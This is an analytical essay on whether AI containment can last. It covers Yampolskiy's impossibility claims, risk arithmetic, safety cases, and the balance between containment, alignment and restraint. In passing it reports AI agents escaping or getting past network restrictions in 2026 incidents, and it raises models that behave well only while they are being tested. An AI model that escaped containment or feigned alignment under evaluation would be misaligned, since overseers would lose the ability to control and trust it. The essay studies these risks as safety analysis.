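Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control to a perpetual motion machine suggests that any remaining risk must eventually lead to disaster. *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to reconstruct his reasoning, also includes the premises that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, that formal verification can never provide complete certainty, and that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential effects are concerned.

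He is very probably right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain, even over an unlimited time. What matters is how the risk changes from year to year:

| Chance of failure each year, if containment has held so far | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
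| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1%, then twice as much each year | 28% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk of containment failing starts at 1% and halves each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 2%. The chance of ever failing can't exceed that total, so containment has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. As long as no single year makes failure certain, containment has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

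The third row shows that containment can be certain to fail eventually even when the risk falls over time, because the total risk can still grow without limit. But here the total grows so slowly that containment would still have about an 87% chance of lasting a million years. Certain eventual failure can therefore have very little practical importance.

The mathematics doesn't determine which row resembles the real world. Risk might fall as people repair flaws, simplify barriers and learn from near misses, or rise as AI systems improve, labs run more copies and staff grow careless. Yampolskiy's premise that AI will keep improving is an argument for the last row, where the risk starts at a tenth of the level in the others but failure is certain within eleven years. It is much stronger than the comparison with perpetual motion, but it needs evidence that attack will improve faster than defence.

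*Why They Disagree* compares his reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep up with new dangers, as he says they have throughout history. They disagree largely over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. Recovery matters because a lab that survives an escape can use what it learns to reduce the next year's risk. People recovered from the incidents of 2026, but an escaped superintelligence might leave nobody able to repair anything, and then only precautions taken beforehand could reduce the risk.

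The remark about partial safety is also too strong. Even if a disaster would be final, a 2% chance of it is far better than a 63% chance. People may reasonably refuse to accept either, but that is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. If we treated the two as equivalent, we would have no reason to improve a setup that can't be perfect.

Containment may not have to last forever. Yampolskiy himself says that researchers generally regard capability control, his term for limits such as containment and shut-off mechanisms, as at best temporary. If the risk of escape is 1% a year, there is a 95% chance that the AI stays contained for five years. If the lab then shuts the AI down and deletes every copy, that AI can no longer escape.

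If the lab instead releases the AI because it now considers it aligned, the risk of escape is replaced by the risk that the lab is wrong. If containment has a 95% chance of holding until release and the lab's judgement has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has about an 86% chance of a good outcome (0.95 × 0.9). A shorter containment period makes escape less likely, but it may also make the judgement less reliable because the lab has less time to study the AI.

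Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking how people can keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than themselves. One lab's plan to contain one AI for five years doesn't answer that, because other labs will build other systems, each with its own risk. If every new generation is as risky as the last, the total risk grows without limit, as it does with a constant 1% a year. The total stays finite only if the risk falls quickly from one generation to the next or people stop building systems that need containing.

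## What the distinction changes in safety arguments

People who argue about containment usually want to settle something else, such as whether a company should build an AGI at all. They often go straight from what containment can do to what the company should do, and leave out a premise on the way. Four arguments of this kind are common:

| Premise | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can contain an AGI | Nobody should build one | Nothing else would make an AGI safe enough, and its benefits don't justify the danger |
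| People can contain an AGI | They may go on building one | The builders will contain theirs, and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| No containment is perfect | Containment is worthless | A barrier that sometimes fails does no good overall |
| Nobody has shown that containment is impossible | It will probably work | If it were likely to fail, somebody would have proved it impossible by now |

Some of the missing premises may be true, but facts about containment alone don't establish any of them.

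### When impossibility would justify a ban

Even if no useful setup can contain a superintelligence, a company could reply that it intends to align its system, so the system won't need containment. Anyone who argues for a ban because containment is impossible must therefore also argue that alignment will probably fail, or that nobody could tell in time whether it had worked. The impossibility must also apply to the system in question. A proof about superintelligence wouldn't cover a human-level AGI that a lab tests for two weeks and then deletes.

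People can also argue for a ban without claiming that anything is impossible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

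Refuting every impossibility proof would not affect this argument. Critics would have to dispute the 10% figure or show that a halt would do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some of the downsides of a halt, including the loss of beneficial AI and some risk of authoritarian rule.

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is pessimistic about AGI but still accepts the distinction between impossible and difficult. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he lists dozens of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice.

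His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, in which each unit passes its total through a function. Most networks once used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that made it hard to train networks with many layers. Researchers took decades to find that a simple function, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better.

Yudkowsky thinks AGI developers won't get decades of trial and error. In his view, their first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence has to work, because a failure would leave nobody to try again, and they have to succeed before less careful developers catch up. But he doesn't demand perfection, and would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

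Most of the essay is about alignment, but he also writes that an AGI much smarter than people could probably escape containment if people look at its outputs. This is a claim about likelihood, so a proof that some setup *could* hold wouldn't refute it, though evidence that a particular setup resists very strong attackers would weaken it somewhat.

### Adding a barrier, or building because of it

Suppose a company will run a new AI system regardless of advice, and the system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A barrier that stops half of those disasters cuts the risk to 10%. This is a large improvement, so the barrier is valuable even though it is imperfect.

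If the company would never have run the system without a barrier, the same barrier, backed by the same evidence, raises the risk from zero to 10%. Even a barrier that stops 95% of disasters raises it to 1% (20% × 5%). That risk may be worth taking if the system would do enough good, but the barrier's success rate doesn't show that it would.

Most real cases lie between these two, because a barrier makes a project somewhat more likely to go ahead. Let *q* be the chance that the company runs the system without the barrier, *r* the chance that it does so with the barrier, and *f* the share of disasters that the barrier fails to stop. The barrier reduces the overall risk only if *r* × *f* is less than *q*. With a 20% chance of disaster whenever the system runs without a barrier, the results are:

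| Chance of running without the barrier | Chance of running with it | Disasters it stops | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 100% | 95% | 8% | 1% |

If the barrier turns a 40% chance of going ahead into a certainty, it has to stop 60% of disasters just to break even.

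A company therefore can't describe its barrier in whichever way suits the audience. If the directors approved the project because of the barrier, the company is relying on it, and shouldn't tell the public that the barrier is an extra precaution for a system that would have existed anyway.

The company may answer that a rival would build an equally dangerous system, so the risk was never zero. That answer works if the company's contained system prevents the rival's from running. If both run, the rival's system carries a 20% risk of disaster and the company's carries a 1% risk. The chance of at least one disaster is then 20.8%, assuming the risks are independent.

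All these figures depend on what "stops 95% of disasters" means. A sandbox that contains 95% of weak systems might contain none of the systems capable of causing a disaster, in which case the risk stays at 20%.

The figures also have to describe what the company will do. If it could run a barrier that stops 95% of disasters, but will let the barrier decay until it stops only half, then the project adds a 10% risk. The argument that building may continue because containment is possible overlooks this risk, because it considers only what the company is able to do.

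### The climber and the chalk

There is a more radical argument, that safety measures can be dangerous even when people would build the system anyway. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually, and from a height that might kill her. So it would be wrong to give her the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

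1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.
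5. So we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Without a barrier, an AI causes a disaster next year that kills 10,000 people. With the barrier, there is a 50% chance of no disaster and a 50% chance that the AI, by then more powerful, kills a million people in five years' time. The barrier halves the chance of disaster but raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 500,000. It would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the chance of disaster below 1%.

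Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

*Optimists* deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Getting close to perfect safety also takes increasingly fine control, while doing damage takes very little. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and one such moment could be enough for containment to fail. These are good reasons to expect failures, but not to be certain of them. An imperfect barrier can have a good chance of lasting forever if its yearly risk of failure falls quickly enough, as the previous section showed.

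*Mitigators* accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage, like someone who hangs a net below a climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same human weaknesses would undermine mitigation, and that mitigation might also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they don't object to ordinary mitigation that doesn't speed up AI development, such as preparing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. They also concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so she might be hurt less on average.

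They list containment as a mitigation strategy, and whether it resembles chalk or handles depends on the barrier. A filter is like chalk if it blocks an AI's clumsier attempts at harm and so leads the AI's owners to give it more power. A barrier is more like a handle if it keeps the AI away from power stations and laboratories however capable the AI becomes.

*Holists* object to judging everything by the first disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it means the first disaster will be the larger one in the town. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, and that the loss of the village might have led the town to protect itself. They accept that such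 cases are complicated.

Other holists argue that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if a safety measure makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. But people can also learn from accidents that cause far fewer than 10,000 deaths. OpenAI restructured its research systems after the July escape, and a barrier with good alarms can let people learn this kind of lesson with little harm.

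The third premise, that safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails, seems the weakest. It assumes that people will keep increasing the AI's power for as long as nothing goes wrong. Competition makes that a reasonable prediction about many companies, but it doesn't follow from using a barrier. If a lab holds its AI at a fixed level of capability, or deletes it after a two-week test, the barrier makes failure less likely without making the AI more powerful. The argument is therefore a better reason to combine containment with a limit on capability than to give up containment.

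The argument also loses force when the first failure would already kill everyone, because a climber who is high enough to die in a fall is no worse off falling from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a powerful AI could do worse than kill people. Without that possibility, delaying a fatal failure would give everyone more years to live.

### Who has to show what

Yampolskiy thinks nobody should take the possibility of control for granted. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that people could control a superintelligence. He defines the control problem as staying safely in control of a superintelligence *while benefiting* from it, so the vault a mile underground wouldn't meet his definition.

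The obvious reply is that failing to prove something doesn't disprove it. The paper quotes Yudkowsky's version, which is that calling a problem impossible makes a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success refutes it, as happened with heavier-than-air flight. At the time, he thought it more likely that people could solve the problem but wouldn't do so soon enough.

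The reply is correct, but it doesn't help optimists much. The lack of a proof that containment is impossible doesn't show that it will probably work. People spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines before anyone had proved them impossible, and they all failed. Even if containment is possible, it may still be unlikely to work.

How much evidence someone has to provide should depend on what they want to do. Mathematicians worked on Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years without knowing whether a proof existed, and the worst outcome was wasted effort. A researcher who spends a year improving a sandbox also risks only wasted effort, and doesn't need to prove first that secure containment is possible. A company that switches on a superintelligence puts everyone else at risk, so it should have to provide much more evidence. Proving that secure containment is possible would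 not be enough, because the company might still fail to contain its system, but an absolute guarantee would be more than people require of aircraft or power stations.

The public statement on superintelligence of October 2025 comes close to this standard. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly backs it. Agreement that safe development is possible wouldn't meet the first condition, which requires consensus that it "will be done" safely. Signatories don't have to believe that safe superintelligence is impossible, and the word "until" suggests that many of them don't. The first condition doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how small a risk counts as safe.

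Some developers now accept part of the burden, at least in words. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that passing successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since monitoring has become harder as the models have improved.

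"Sufficient" still needs a definition, and Altman and Brockman admit that applying such standards will take some judgement. A developer that judges its own safeguards has an interest in finding them sufficient. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the same day for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Such laws would let outsiders make at least some of these judgements.

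### What a safety case must claim

Engineers in other dangerous industries already use safety cases to meet a burden like this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

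"It is possible to contain this model" can't be the main claim of a safety case, because it is compatible with any probability of failure short of certainty. The claim has to set a limit for a named system and use. For example: *during fourteen days of testing, this version of the model, working on this list of tasks in this setup, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting anything outside the test network.* The lab could then divide the 1 in 1,000 among the ways that containment might fail:

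- An unknown software flaw lets the model out: 1 in 2,500. The evidence might be that skilled attackers and the strongest available AI systems tried to break out and failed.
- Somebody configures the network wrongly: 1 in 2,500. The evidence might be a record of independent checks on similar networks.
- A member of staff opens a path: 1 in 5,000. The evidence might be that no one person can change the restrictions.

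If these are the only ways out, the total chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the three, which is 1 in 1,000, even if the failures are related. A critic can dispute a particular number or suggest a way out that the list omits, which is hard to do with a general assurance that the sandbox is secure.

A lab would need about 7,500 independent trials without a failure to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 2,500 by testing alone, with 95% confidence. The chance of a serious mistake in the safety case could also reach the 1 in 1,000 limit by itself, so an honest lab might have to claim a higher limit.

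A safety case should also specify when it stops applying. A new version of the model, an extra tool or a new service inside the sandbox could invalidate its evidence.

OpenAI began to describe its approach in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says this is because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover the reinforcement learning stage of training, but not later use of the model by staff or customers.

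The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of its newest models attack the sandbox, the systems that host it and every service the model could reach. It also recommends records that nobody can alter and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't know whether this would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today".

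OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other processes, by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a new "control room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop.

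That last measure is specific enough to use in a safety case, because outsiders could test it. But it only counts time from when somebody gives the command, so the case would also need a limit on how long it takes to notice trouble and an estimate of what the model could do in the meantime. The attacks by OpenAI's own models are also useful evidence, but only about attackers of roughly their ability. To complete the case, a developer would still have to argue that such evidence supports a stated limit on the chance of failure.

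### Containment, alignment and restraint

Beliefs about containment also affect how people should divide their effort among containment, alignment and *restraint*, which means delaying AI systems, limiting their capability or not building them.

| Belief | Containment | Alignment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful setup can ever hold a superintelligence | Only for weaker systems | Essential before anyone builds a superintelligence | Permanent, unless alignment succeeds |
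| A setup could hold one, but nobody knows how to build it yet | Research, with practice on weaker systems | Continues alongside, in case it succeeds sooner | Until one of the two is good enough |
| Labs know how to build the setup but won't take the trouble | Cheaper barriers, inspections and legal requirements | Useful, though careless labs may neglect it too | Until labs comply |
| Setups will hold, but answers can still do harm | Narrower output | Most of the effort, along with better ways to check answers | Limits on acting on answers that nobody can check |

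A pause in AGI development gives researchers time to solve containment if the problem is only difficult. If containment is impossible, researching it during the pause achieves nothing, and only alignment or a permanent ban would help. Someone unsure which is true has a reason to fund some work on impossibility proofs, because a convincing one would prevent a lot of wasted effort.

The length of the pause matters as well. OpenAI halted training for 11 days after another agent got past its network restrictions in September, according to IT之家, and Republic World reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Those periods are reasonable for repairing a known flaw but far too short for discovering the contents of Yudkowsky's textbook. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades and would forbid any training run of more than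 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required.

Restraint also depends on what people can and will do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that even an agreement among all powerful developers would only postpone the problem, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Someone who rejects containment because people won't do it properly should judge a worldwide halt by the same standard.

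OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI gives more weight to alignment and to controls on the surrounding system. This is sensible if training and testing give good evidence of alignment. But if a model can behave well only while it thinks it is being tested, OpenAI would be loosening the barriers based on misleading evidence.

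In OpenAI's November statement, Altman and Brockman also warn that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. They therefore want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, though these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Such limits would also make containment easier, because the system being contained would be less capable.
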